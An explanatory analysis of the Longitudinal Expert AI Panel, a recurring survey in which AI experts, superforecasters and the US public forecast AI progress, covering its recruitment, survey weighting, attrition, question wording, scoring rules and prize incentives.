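# The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: how experts and superforecasters forecast AI, and how their forecasts change

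## What the panel is and why it was set up

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey in which AI experts, superforecasters (unusually accurate forecasters) and members of the US public give numerical estimates of what AI systems will be able to do, how much people will use them, and how they will affect work, science, health and security. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which develops forecasting methods for high-stakes decisions, launched the survey in June 2025. Roughly every month, FRI sends the panel a new round, or wave, of five or six questions on one theme. About 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public took part in the first three waves.

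*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the panel's design. Eleven of the working paper's 23 authors work at FRI, and nearly all the others are university researchers. The corresponding author is Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) identifies him as LEAP's principal investigator and FRI's director of research. Another author, the psychologist Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, is FRI's chief scientist. The organization builds on his work, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI*.

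Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and Craig Falls, an individual, fund the panel. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create it, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. FRI pays each expert $2,000 for a full year of twelve waves, or about $167 per wave. Wave 2 drew 277 experts, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). At that turnout, expert fees alone would come to about $554,000 a year. The grant would cover just under two years of those fees, with nothing left for staff, superforecasters or prizes. FRI plans to run the panel for at least three years, until mid-2028 or later.

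The project responds to a disagreement about how fast AI will advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's launch post of November 2025 quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had predicted in January of that year that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things." Skeptics such as the economist Daron Acemoglu expected a modest gain in productivity at best. Company heads also have products to sell, and *The Economist*, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, suspected that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing." Officials still consult experts, but Murphy and colleagues argue that nobody had systematically collected what a wide range of those experts expect, in a form that events could prove wrong. They therefore invited the kind of people policymakers would be most likely to consult.

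### Probabilistic forecasts and superforecasters

A probabilistic forecast states how likely an outcome is as a number. The usual alternative is a vague phrase. Tetlock's example, in an article from Harvard Kennedy School, is "a distinct possibility," which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance, so whoever uses it can claim afterwards to have been right. A single forecast of 70% is not much easier to refute, since events with a 30% chance do happen. Many such forecasts together are easier to check, because about seven in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives 70% should occur. LEAP depends on persuading eminent people to give numerical forecasts, which Tetlock says they avoid because they can at best tie with less eminent forecasters and will lose status if they are wrong.

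For quantities, FRI usually asks for three values instead of one probability. For example, experts forecast the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. An expert who answers 9%, 18% and 28% sees a one-in-four chance that the true share will be below 9%, an even chance that it will be below 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 28%. Those three figures are the median expert's answers. The "median expert" refers to the middle value when all the experts' answers to a question are put in order, not to a particular person.

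The idea of a superforecaster grew out of Tetlock's doubts about expertise. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that highly credentialed analysts in the 1980s disagreed so deeply about the course of the Cold War that Tetlock wondered what the word "expert" meant. Forecasting tournaments were a way to find out who was good at forecasting. The most important was the Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran on geopolitical questions.

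Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing among the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a given year of the IARPA tournament. Good Judgment Inc. also adds the best performers on Good Judgment Open, its public website for geopolitical forecasting, to the pool of superforecasters. FRI recruited LEAP's superforecasters through the company.

Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that forecasters who placed in the top 2% stayed ahead across three consecutive years of the tournament. If their success had been luck, they should have slipped back toward the average the next year. This is good evidence of skill in forecasting geopolitics, but it does not establish that the same people can foresee the course of AI, or of anything else several decades out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters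 and subject specialists performed about equally well on 38 near-term questions in the institute's 2022 tournament on long-term risks.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test of machine forecasting, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). That September, FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard of risk forecasts made entirely by language models.

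### Five weaknesses of earlier surveys

Researchers had been polling AI specialists for more than a decade before LEAP began. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published a survey in 2014, Toby Walsh published another in 2017, and Katja Grace and colleagues published two large ones in 2018 and 2024. Most of these surveys polled researchers who had published at leading machine-learning and computer-science conferences. Murphy and colleagues find five problems with these surveys and offer a remedy for each, though some remedies are stronger than others.

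A list of conference authors leaves out most economists, company staff and policy researchers, and the authors who reply may differ from those who do not. Müller and Bostrom found that specialists in the theory of AI were more likely to respond to their survey and more likely to worry about AI's harms. FRI invites computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals, and weights their answers so that the respondents resemble the people it set out to reach. Weighting can correct only for traits that FRI has measured, such as age, education or employer, so it would not remove the bias if people with strong views about AI were keener to join than others of the same age and job.

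Most earlier polls also surveyed people only once. The closest to a panel were two 2022 studies that matched some of their respondents to people who had answered Grace's first survey. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed its panel to survey the same people repeatedly. In Wave 8 it repeated a Wave 1 question for the first time, on AI's impact on society by 2040, and 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both waves, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Any panel risks losing members. Expert completions fell by 23% between Waves 1 and 2, then by only 4% between Waves 2 and 3. If skeptics leave faster than enthusiasts, the average forecast rises without anyone changing their mind. Comparing only people who answered both times removes this error.

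Vague questions are a third problem. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked for opinions on AI's impact over the next twenty years, and no event could prove an answer of "positive" wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) writes resolution criteria, the rules for settling a question, and shows them to the panel before anyone answers. In Wave 9, FRI asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the order did not count because the models had already been released. With looser wording, forecasters on both sides could have claimed to be right.

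Such precision makes the forecast narrower than what most readers care about, which is probably whether governments will step in at all. Precise questions can also be misunderstood, and FRI dropped an early one, on the use of AI in school lessons, because so many respondents had misread it. FRI still asks some opinion questions. In Wave 8 it asked whether AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, much as Pew had done.

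Nobody can check a forecast for 2060 in time to decide whom to trust today. Earlier surveys typically asked for forecasts 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. FRI asks about both near and distant dates. Its first questions came due at the end of 2025, while some in Wave 10, including one on US life expectancy, run to 2100. FRI hopes that accuracy on the near questions will show whose distant forecasts deserve more weight.

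This seems to me the shakiest of the five remedies.

When FRI researchers looked back at the 2022 tournament, they found no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their long-term beliefs, so forecasters' track records could not settle the dispute between camps. Murphy and colleagues expect LEAP to provide a sharper test as its questions for 2027 and 2030 resolve. Even if that test shows a clear correlation, skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting the economy of 2050.

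The last problem is that respondents may not put in much effort. Pew designs the surveys for its standing US panel to take ten to fifteen minutes, and Grace and colleagues paid respondents the same regardless of accuracy. Respondents in a hurry may guess, and those with strong feelings may report what they hope or fear instead of what they expect. FRI gives panelists background data with each question, pays them to take part and adds prizes for accuracy. In the first three waves, the median time spent on a survey was 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for members of the public.

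The prizes rest on proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score, the classic example, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For someone who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

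The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they report 90%, perhaps to sound bold. This gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe on questions that resolve within a year or two, but it can hardly affect a forecast for 2100 much.

The background data can bias the whole panel because everyone starts from the same figure. For the question about work hours, FRI showed the panel a baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of an economics paper. The revised version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Some forecasters might have answered higher had they seen the later number, and averaging hundreds of forecasts does not cancel an error they all share.

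### The waves so far

FRI published the results of the first three waves together on November 10, 2025, and has reported on later waves one at a time. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers Wave 4, which included questions on technology companies' valuations and hiring. The date for Wave 5 comes from Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), and the date for Wave 10 comes from FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

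| Wave | Theme | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General AI progress | Survey: June to August 2025 |
| 2 | AI in science and medicine | Survey: August 18 to September 15, 2025 |
| 3 | Adoption and social impact | Results: November 10, 2025 |
| 4 | AI research and development | Between Waves 3 and 5 |
| 5 | Security and geopolitics | Results: February 23, 2026 |
| 6 | Economic effects | Between Waves 5 and 8 |
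| 7 | Robotics | Between Waves 5 and 8 |
| 8 | Long-term timelines | Survey: April 20 to May 11, 2026 |
| 9 | Major risks | Survey: May 19 to June 10, 2026 |
| 10 | Benefits | Survey: June 16 to July 7, 2026 |

The order of Waves 5 to 7 is inferred from FRI's Wave 8 post, which appears to list recent themes from latest to earliest. FRI ran ten waves in about thirteen months, a little slower than the twelve a year it had planned.

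The themes have also departed from the plan. At launch, FRI listed nine themes for the waves after the third. The list included markets, and AI safety and alignment, but neither had its own wave among the first ten. Wave 10 covered benefits, which were not on the list, and FRI presented it as a counterpoint to Wave 9, which covered risks. For many questions in both waves, panelists give one forecast for slow AI progress by 2030 and another for rapid progress. Only the forecasts for the scenario that occurs can be scored.

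## Who answers, and how their answers are weighted

FRI listed more than 4,000 experts for LEAP, and 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. How well the published forecasts represent the listed experts depends on whom FRI invited, who accepted, and how much weighting can correct for differences between the respondents and the full list.

### How FRI found its experts

To find computer scientists, FRI took the 200 most-cited authors of AI papers published since 2012 from OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, and added 100 researchers who had started publishing more recently. OpenAlex defines AI broadly. The topics FRI searched range from reinforcement learning to earthquake warnings and the mapping of mineral deposits, so some people on the list may know little about the large language models behind the current boom. To bring in younger researchers, FRI also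 invited those who were lead authors on the best-reviewed papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences.

Most of the economists came from RePEc, an economics database. FRI searched it for highly cited authors who had written about AI and technological change, and separately for leading authors on growth and innovation more generally. Because of a clerical error, it took 57 people from the second search instead of 50. The threshold was fairly low, at 400 citations or a post at a top-50 institution. FRI also invited the 60 current and former members of the US Economic Experts Panel, without applying this threshold, to represent prominent economists in every field. It later added speakers and attendees from conferences on the economics of AI.

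Industry staff were the hardest to find. FRI wanted 220 contributors to models from the leading AI developers and found 209. It also wanted 550 technical staff from well-funded AI companies such as Waymo and Databricks, and found 370. Crunchbase, the business database FRI used for the second group, had no contact details for staff at ten of the 30 companies.

To recruit policy professionals, FRI listed 62 think tanks, or AI programs within them, and invited five randomly chosen researchers from each. Where 10% or fewer replied, it invited 20 more, and where between 10% and 20% did, it invited ten more. This should have helped to stop a few institutions with high response rates from dominating the group, but 75 of the 119 policy experts who took part work at 17 organizations.

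FRI also invited the 173 people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI, and 12 took part. It sent another 172 invitations to people whom other invitees had recommended. FRI asked each recommender for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This is a sensible guard against recruiting circles of friends, although the second pair may have been less willing to join. Referred people had to qualify for one of the other lists or have a minimum number of citations. Only seven of those who enrolled did not meet this requirement.

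The panel is distinguished, but less so than the people on FRI's invitation lists. Ten of its 76 computer scientists are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI. The median computer scientist on the panel has 7,100 citations, against about 138,000 for the people FRI first picked from OpenAlex. Of the 68 economists, 54 are professors. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

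### How many accepted

Murphy and colleagues give the size of each list and how many people on it completed at least one survey. The last column below is the second number divided by the first, assuming FRI invited everyone on the full list.

| Group | First list | Full list | Took part | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
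| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

These participants add up to 280. Elsewhere the same paper lists 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts, for a total of 339, which raises the overall response rate to about 8%.

The counts differ partly because the table groups people by the list on which FRI found them, whereas the larger count uses the job they reported when they enrolled. A much-cited academic who now works at an AI lab would move from computer science to industry. But moving people between groups cannot add 59 to the total, and the paper does not explain the gap. Referrals might account for it if the table leaves them out. About a third of the 172 would have had to join, which is plausible for people whom a colleague had recommended. Alternatively, the table may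 be an older count. A footnote gives the groups' shares of respondents "after reassignment" as 22%, 24%, 20% and 34%, which match the 280 better than the 339.

On either count, more than 90% of the listed experts did not take part. The industry participation rate is the most troubling, because people who build AI systems may know things about unreleased models that other panelists don't.

Superforecasters were much easier to recruit. FRI invited 67, and 60 (90%) took part. FRI does not reweight their answers. Few refused, so weighting would have little to correct. But Murphy and colleagues do not say how they chose those 67 people, so the results may not hold for superforecasters in general.

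The 1,400 members of the public come from CloudResearch Connect, an online platform for research participants. FRI first invited about 2,600 people who had stuck with its earlier projects, some of which lasted several weeks. It then ran two smaller rounds, one for Republicans over 50 and one for people with no more than a high school education, because too few people in those groups had answered. About half of those invited took part. FRI weights this group to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. Even with these weights, the group may be unusually willing to take forecasting surveys.

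Engaged volunteers may still misunderstand the questions, which could explain why the public expects less from AI than the experts do. To check, FRI looked at 832 of them who had answered 24 short-term questions in an earlier project, about topics such as the weather and share prices, and compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half. The two halves were statistically indistinguishable on 50% of 68 forecasts about AI progress. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. If confusion were lowering the public's forecasts, the more accurate half should have given clearly higher ones.

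### How raking works

Weighting is meant to correct for uneven response. If a group makes up 10% of those invited and 20% of those who answer, each member can count for roughly half a person. This is easy with one trait, but FRI wants its experts to match on eight: age, gender, continent, education, years of experience, profession, employment at a top AI lab, and ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the best ways to use resources to improve the world. Sorting the 339 experts by every combination of FRI's categories would produce 6,144 groups, nearly all of them empty.

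Raking, a common polling method, avoids this problem by correcting for one trait at a time and repeating the cycle until all the totals are close to their targets. In an invented panel of 100 experts, 50 have ties to effective altruism and 12 work at top labs, but the shares among the people invited were 25% and 20%.

The first correction, for ties to effective altruism, gives people with ties a weight of 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 1.5, so that the 50 people with ties count as 25. This also lowers the lab staff's share to 10% of the total. The second correction doubles the weight of lab staff and multiplies everyone else's by eight-ninths. This brings lab staff to 20% but raises the share with ties to effective altruism to 26.7%. A third correction returns that share to 25% and leaves lab staff at 19.8%. Each correction undoes less of the one before, and after a few more the weights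 settle.

| Invented group | People | After 1st correction | After 2nd | After 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, top lab | 8 | 4 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Ties, no top lab | 42 | 21 | 18.7 | 17.5 |
| No ties, top lab | 4 | 6 | 12 | 12.3 |
| No ties, no top lab | 46 | 69 | 61.3 | 62.7 |

As the third row shows, four people now carry about 12% of the total weight, so each counts as roughly three people. The drawback is that if one of them has eccentric views, the whole panel's forecast can move.

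For the real panel, FRI takes its targets from the first invitation list. It also counts the answers of people it added later, including those who came by referral, but these people do not affect the targets. The exception is profession, where FRI gives each of the four groups a quarter of the weight. The panel has 119 policy experts and 68 economists, so before any other correction one economist counts as much as 1.75 policy experts. The figure for "experts" is therefore an average of four professions, and it would be different if FRI had given computer scientists, say, half the weight.

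### What the weights correct

People with ties to effective altruism, many of whom worry about advanced AI, were overrepresented, and staff of the top labs were underrepresented. These were the two largest imbalances, and judging by the groups' reputations, they would skew the forecasts in opposite directions. The figures below compare the people on FRI's first list with those who answered Wave 1.

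| Trait | Invited | Answered | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Has a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |

Taken at face value, the first row means that people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else. FRI defined such ties loosely to get an upper bound, counting funding, even if only the person's employer received it, and any work focused on AI safety or existential risk. The comparison is also slightly inexact because the respondents include people who were not on the first list.

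Only 8% of the Wave 1 experts, fewer than 30 people, are lab staff. The weights roughly double their influence to make up for colleagues who did not reply, but they may not resemble those colleagues. Researchers who have time for a monthly survey, and whose employers allow it, could easily have different views from those without the time or permission.

The weighted figures do not quite match their targets. The share with ties to effective altruism ends up too low, and weighting moves the share with postgraduate degrees further from its target. Murphy and colleagues do not explain why. A cap on very large weights could explain this, as could calculating weights for the whole panel and then applying them to a single wave.

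Weighting changed the forecasts very little. To measure the effect, FRI subtracted each question's unweighted median from its weighted median and divided the result by the standard deviation of the forecasts, which measures their spread. The typical result was zero in all three waves, for both experts and the public. Among experts, the largest changes were a fall of 0.38 standard deviations and a rise of 0.28. If forecasts on a question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a fall of 0.38 would lower the published figure by almost eight points, but shifts this large are rare. Reducing the weight of people with ties to effective altruism also made no meaningful difference to the overall results.

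Weighting can change a forecast only if the people who gain weight disagree with the people who lose it. The small effect therefore suggests that age, employer and ties to effective altruism do little to predict how experts answer, but it doesn't show how much unmeasured traits matter. FRI does not apply the weights when it tests whether two groups differ, such as experts and the public, so those tests still include twice the intended share of people with ties to effective altruism.

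### What weighting cannot repair

If half the invited experts expect rapid progress, and they are twice as likely to join as skeptics of the same ages, jobs and degrees, they will make up two-thirds of the panel, and raking on those traits would not change that share. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they use for weighting may not capture all the variation in opinion.

With a response rate of 8%, the data alone cannot rule out a large error of this sort. If half the respondents hold some belief, they make up 4% of everyone invited. The share of all invitees who hold it could be anywhere from 4%, if no nonrespondents do, to 96%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is at all likely, but narrowing the range requires assuming something about the people who did not respond.

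Some evidence suggests that the experts who responded are not very different from those invited. Half of the respondents have more than ten years' experience, compared with 56% of those invited. Among the top-cited computer scientists, respondents average 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for everyone FRI invited from that group. But similar seniority does not mean similar opinions, since a skeptic who thinks the whole subject is overblown might have as many citations as an enthusiast and less reason to spend an evening on it every month.

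FRI could learn more by putting a single question, such as the one on AI's impact by 2040, to a random sample of the people who declined, and comparing their answers with the panel's. The comparison would be useful even if only a modest share of them replied.

### Who stays

The number of experts completing the survey fell by at most 18% between Waves 1 and 2, so the 23% fall in expert completions that Murphy and colleagues report cannot be right for experts alone. LEAP's Wave 2 report counts 277 experts. A 23% fall would mean that about 360 had answered Wave 1, but only 339 experts completed any of the three surveys.

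The 23% does fit the whole panel, including superforecasters and the public, and so does the 4% fall that followed. The paper's separate figures for each group imply that 14 of the 277 experts (5%) dropped out between Waves 2 and 3, compared with about 55 of the 1,357 people in the whole panel (4%). If the 23% also applies to the whole panel, about 1,760 people answered Wave 1, just under the roughly 1,800 who ever took part. The paper most likely describes a figure for all participants as one for experts.

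The public appears to account for most of the early losses. In Wave 2, 1,022 of the 1,400 members of the public responded (73%), as did 82% of the experts and 58 of the 60 superforecasters. Among the experts, economists had the highest response rate (60 of 68) and industry staff the lowest (57 of 76). Weighting therefore has to rely on industry staff, who were the hardest experts to recruit and the most likely to miss a survey. Between Waves 2 and 3, the policy group shrank fastest, by 7.2%, while the economists lost only one person.

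The most recent evidence, from spring 2026, is a post on Wave 8 by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8. At most 399 people could have answered Wave 1, so at least 66% of those who did also answered Wave 8, about nine months later. Neither this post nor FRI's post on Wave 9 gives the total number of respondents. It would help if FRI published that number with every wave.

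### How much effort they make

FRI tells panelists to expect the survey to take 30 to 40 minutes. The median recorded time is 44 minutes for experts and 90 for superforecasters. Both figures are probably too low, because the timer stops whenever someone leaves the survey window, even to look something up for a forecast.

Superforecasters also write more, though their fee was half the experts'. FRI asks for a written reason with each forecast, and experts' reasons averaged 92 words. A quarter of the experts' reasons were longer than 100 words and 8% were longer than 200, compared with 47% and 23% for superforecasters. Over the three waves, the experts wrote more than 460,000 words, or about 1,360 each.

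The superforecasters' extra effort makes their disagreements with experts harder to interpret. A superforecaster who differs from an expert may be a better forecaster, know less about AI, or have spent twice as long on the question. FRI could partly separate these explanations by checking whether experts who take longer give answers closer to the superforecasters'.

FRI removed two experts and 35 members of the public for low effort, which meant averaging both less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words per written reason. It did not remove people for speed alone, because several panelists finish early by skipping questions on which they have inside information. The panel therefore lacks forecasts on those questions from the people who know most.

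## How a question becomes a published figure

The median expert expects people in the United States to use generative AI in 18% of their working hours by 2030. FRI obtained that figure in Wave 3, when roughly 260 experts each gave up to nine numbers in answer to one question. Reducing more than 2,000 numbers to one involves choices about the data source, the form of the answers, the payments and the statistics, and several of those choices affect what the 18% means.

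### Writing the question

FRI draws its questions from academic papers, policy reports, prediction platforms, the public writings of AI leaders, its academic advisers and the panelists. It tries to cover the inputs to AI (such as investment and electricity), what AI can do, how widely people use it, its effects, and broad scenarios for the future. FRI plans to repeat some questions every year. It asks others only once, so it can respond quickly to a new model or a policy debate.

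For AI use at work, FRI chose an existing measure from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey's methods. Each round collects about 5,000 responses through the survey company Qualtrics, and the researchers weight them to match the US government's main labor survey. They added questions about generative AI in August 2024 and have run the survey every quarter since, so FRI has a good chance of finding a recent estimate for each of its dates.

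In their blog post *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) also announced a public tracker of adoption rates. An adoption rate is the share of people who use the technology at all, so it can't settle a question about hours. A lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a week counts fully toward the adoption rate but adds almost nothing to the hours.

FRI asked what percentage of US work hours a future edition of the economists' study would report as "assisted by generative AI" at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. If the study gives a range, FRI will take the midpoint. If there is no new edition, FRI will choose a comparable national survey, and if it finds no acceptable survey, it will ask the panel for an estimate. Strictly speaking, the experts were forecasting what workers will report in a survey, but FRI leaves out this qualification when it reports that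 generative AI will assist 18% of work hours.

It is also unclear what counts as an assisted hour. One panelist asked which figure would count if AI took 30 minutes to produce a brief that used to take five hours. A survey of workers would probably record 30 minutes for the brief and nothing for a job that no longer exists. Some forecasters pointed out that AI's effect on work could therefore grow while the measured share stayed flat or fell.

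FRI showed respondents a baseline of 2%, which has since been revised to 4.1%. An attentive panelist could have noticed the error, because FRI described the baseline as the average of the range in the St. Louis Fed's study but gave that range as 1.3% to 5.4%, which has a midpoint of about 3.4%.

The median expert's forecast for the end of 2025 was 4%, slightly below the revised figure of 4.1% for November 2024. Few experts would have forecast a fall in AI use if they had known the revised figure. The effect on the 2030 forecast of 18% is harder to guess. An expert who reached 18% by multiplying the 2% baseline by nine would have answered 37% if the baseline had been 4.1%. An expert who thought directly about how much office work AI could help with by 2030 might have answered 18% either way. Murphy and colleagues describe the same forecast as a ninefold rise in their detailed results and a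 fourfold rise in their abstract because they use different baselines.

### What panelists enter

Panelists type their forecasts into boxes on a survey website or drag points on a chart of past data. For work hours, FRI asked for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of what the forecaster expects at each date. FRI also asks for probabilities and single best estimates, and scores each kind of answer by a different rule.

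| Answer | Example | Scoring rule | Best answer on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040? | Brier score | The forecaster's true probability |
| Percentiles | What share of US work hours will generative AI assist in 2030? | S-score | The forecaster's true percentiles |
| Point estimate | What share of LEAP experts will call hallucination a serious limitation of AI at the end of 2030? | Squared error | The average of the outcomes the forecaster expects |

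The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million reward. "Hallucination" means an AI system giving false information that sounds plausible.

FRI can also use the percentile format to ask for a date. In Wave 4, it asked when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of at least $10 billion. FRI reports that the median expert saw a 5% chance of this by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

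Forecasters answer some questions with several probabilities that must add up to 100%, such as the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. For these questions, FRI reports the average forecast, because the medians for the separate options might not add up to 100%. The choice makes a small difference. Experts' average forecast for rapid progress by 2030 was 23%, while their median was 20%.

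Before calculating anything, FRI changes each impossible answer to the nearest possible value and drops any set of percentiles in the wrong order, such as a 25th percentile above the median. It also raised forecasts for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to at least 19%, since the best score so far can't fall. These corrections affect less than 1% of forecasts.

### How honest answers earn the best score

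FRI scores probability forecasts with the Brier score. If a forecaster reports a probability that differs from their real belief, the expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the difference.

Percentiles need a different rule because a forecast of the 25th percentile is supposed to be too low three times out of four. FRI uses the S-score, which statisticians also call pinball loss. For a percentile *a* (written as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75), a forecast *q* and an outcome *x*, the penalty is

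*a*(*x* − *q*) if the outcome is above the forecast, and

(1 − *a*)(*q* − *x*) if the outcome is below it.

For the 25th percentile, the penalty is therefore 0.75 for each point by which the forecast is too high and 0.25 for each point by which it is too low. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the expected penalty as long as the chance of being too high is less than one in four. Beyond that, raising it increases the expected penalty, so the best forecast is the forecaster's true 25th percentile.

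Suppose a forecaster thinks that the share of work hours in 2030 is equally likely to be 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50%. If honest, the forecaster would report 10%, 20% and 30% as the percentiles. The table gives the average penalty for each possible report.

| Percentile | Report 5% | Report 10% | Report 20% | Report 30% | Report 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 4.5 | **4.25** | 5.75 | 9.25 | 20.25 |
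| 50th | 9 | 7.5 | **6.5** | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 75th | 13.5 | 10.75 | 7.25 | **5.75** | 6.75 |

The honest answer has the lowest penalty in each row, shown in bold. Someone who moved the outer percentiles to 20% to sound more certain would expect to lose 1.5 points on each.

The rule also rewards a narrow range when it is justified. If the true share in 2030 is 18%, the median expert's answers of 9%, 18% and 28% receive a total penalty of 4.75, while a confident forecaster's answers of 17%, 18% and 19% receive 0.5. But if the true share is 25%, the confident forecaster does worse, with a penalty of 10 compared with the median expert's 8.25.

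FRI scores point estimates by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The best answer under this rule is the forecaster's average expectation, which may differ from the median. In the example above, the average of the five outcomes is 23% and the median is 20%. Murphy and colleagues use the question about AI's limitations as their example of a point estimate, but label the published answers as 50th-percentile forecasts. A panelist with lopsided expectations could reasonably wonder whether to give the average or the median, though the difference would usually be small.

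FRI combines scores from different questions into prizes, so it has to put them on a common scale. An error of ten percentage points in a share of work hours matters more than an error of ten billion dollars in global investment. FRI also adjusts for the difficulty of each question, but has left the full method for a later publication.

### Payments and prizes

Most of the money panelists can count on does not depend on their forecasts. Superforecasters get a flat fee of $83 per survey, and members of the public get $8. At the median recorded times, the flat fees come to roughly $227 an hour for experts, $56 for superforecasters and $17 for the public. The true rates are probably lower because the recorded times are too short.

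FRI gives separate prizes for written reasons. In Waves 1 and 2, it offered ten prizes of $200 in each survey for the most thoughtful and informative explanations. People and language models judge the entries together, and FRI keeps the criteria secret so that panelists can't tailor their answers to them. In the open-ended questions, FRI told panelists that they were likely to win by naming an important point that others rarely mention but would accept on reflection. This is a good way to collect arguments, but it may also encourage people to write about unusual considerations that had little influence on their own forecasts.

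Prizes for accuracy are meant to encourage honesty, but the scoring rules guarantee this only if a better score always earns proportionally more money. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers could encourage more extreme forecasts. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, explain that when only the highest-ranked forecasters win prizes, contestants care about beating the others rather than about their expected score.

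If 100 forecasters compete for a single prize for the best score, and all believe an event has a 70% chance, they tie by all reporting 70%. A forecaster who reports 100% instead will beat the other 99 whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so honest reporting is a poor strategy. With many questions, a gamble on one matters less, but a forecaster who is behind still has a reason to take risks.

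FRI could avoid the problem by paying for every improvement in score, or by running a lottery where each forecaster's chance of winning rises in proportion to their score. The paper mentions a respondent's "chance of winning a prize", which could describe either a contest or a lottery, so it is unclear how well FRI's prizes protect against exaggeration. FRI does promise that answering an extra question will never reduce anyone's chance of a prize, which removes one reason to skip hard questions.

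Even a perfectly designed payment would do little to encourage honest forecasts on a question that settles in 2040. Suppose FRI paid $100 for each point of the Brier score, and a panelist who believed 60% reported 80%. The panelist would expect to lose 0.04 points, or $4. At an interest rate of 5%, $4 in 15 years is worth less than $2 today. If the panelist also thinks there is only a 50% chance that FRI will still be around to pay, the expected cost of exaggerating falls below $1. Someone who wants policymakers to take AI more seriously, or less, might be willing to pay that.

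The 2030 forecast for work hours is better protected against distortion because panelists also gave forecasts for 2025 and 2027. Someone who distorted the 2030 figure but kept the earlier ones honest would produce an odd-looking curve. The question about whether AI will be as important by 2040 as electricity or the Industrial Revolution has no such check. FRI told panelists that it would never settle that question, because the answer is inherently subjective, and offered only the prizes for written reasons.

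For distant questions, FRI relies mostly on panelists' goodwill and professional pride, so the scoring rules are not evidence that the forecasts for 2040 are honest. Goodwill and pride may well be enough, since most panelists have no obvious reason to mislead a survey that publishes group results, and a small prize would hardly matter to a well-paid lab researcher.

### From individual answers to 18%

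The headline figure is the weighted median of the experts' 50th-percentile forecasts, the value with half the total survey weight on each side. FRI also takes the weighted medians of their 25th- and 75th-percentile forecasts. The results for work hours were as follows.

| Experts' forecasts | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 25th percentiles | 2.5% | 5% | 9% |
| Median of the 50th percentiles | 4% | 8% | 18% |
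| Median of the 75th percentiles | 6% | 14% | 28% |
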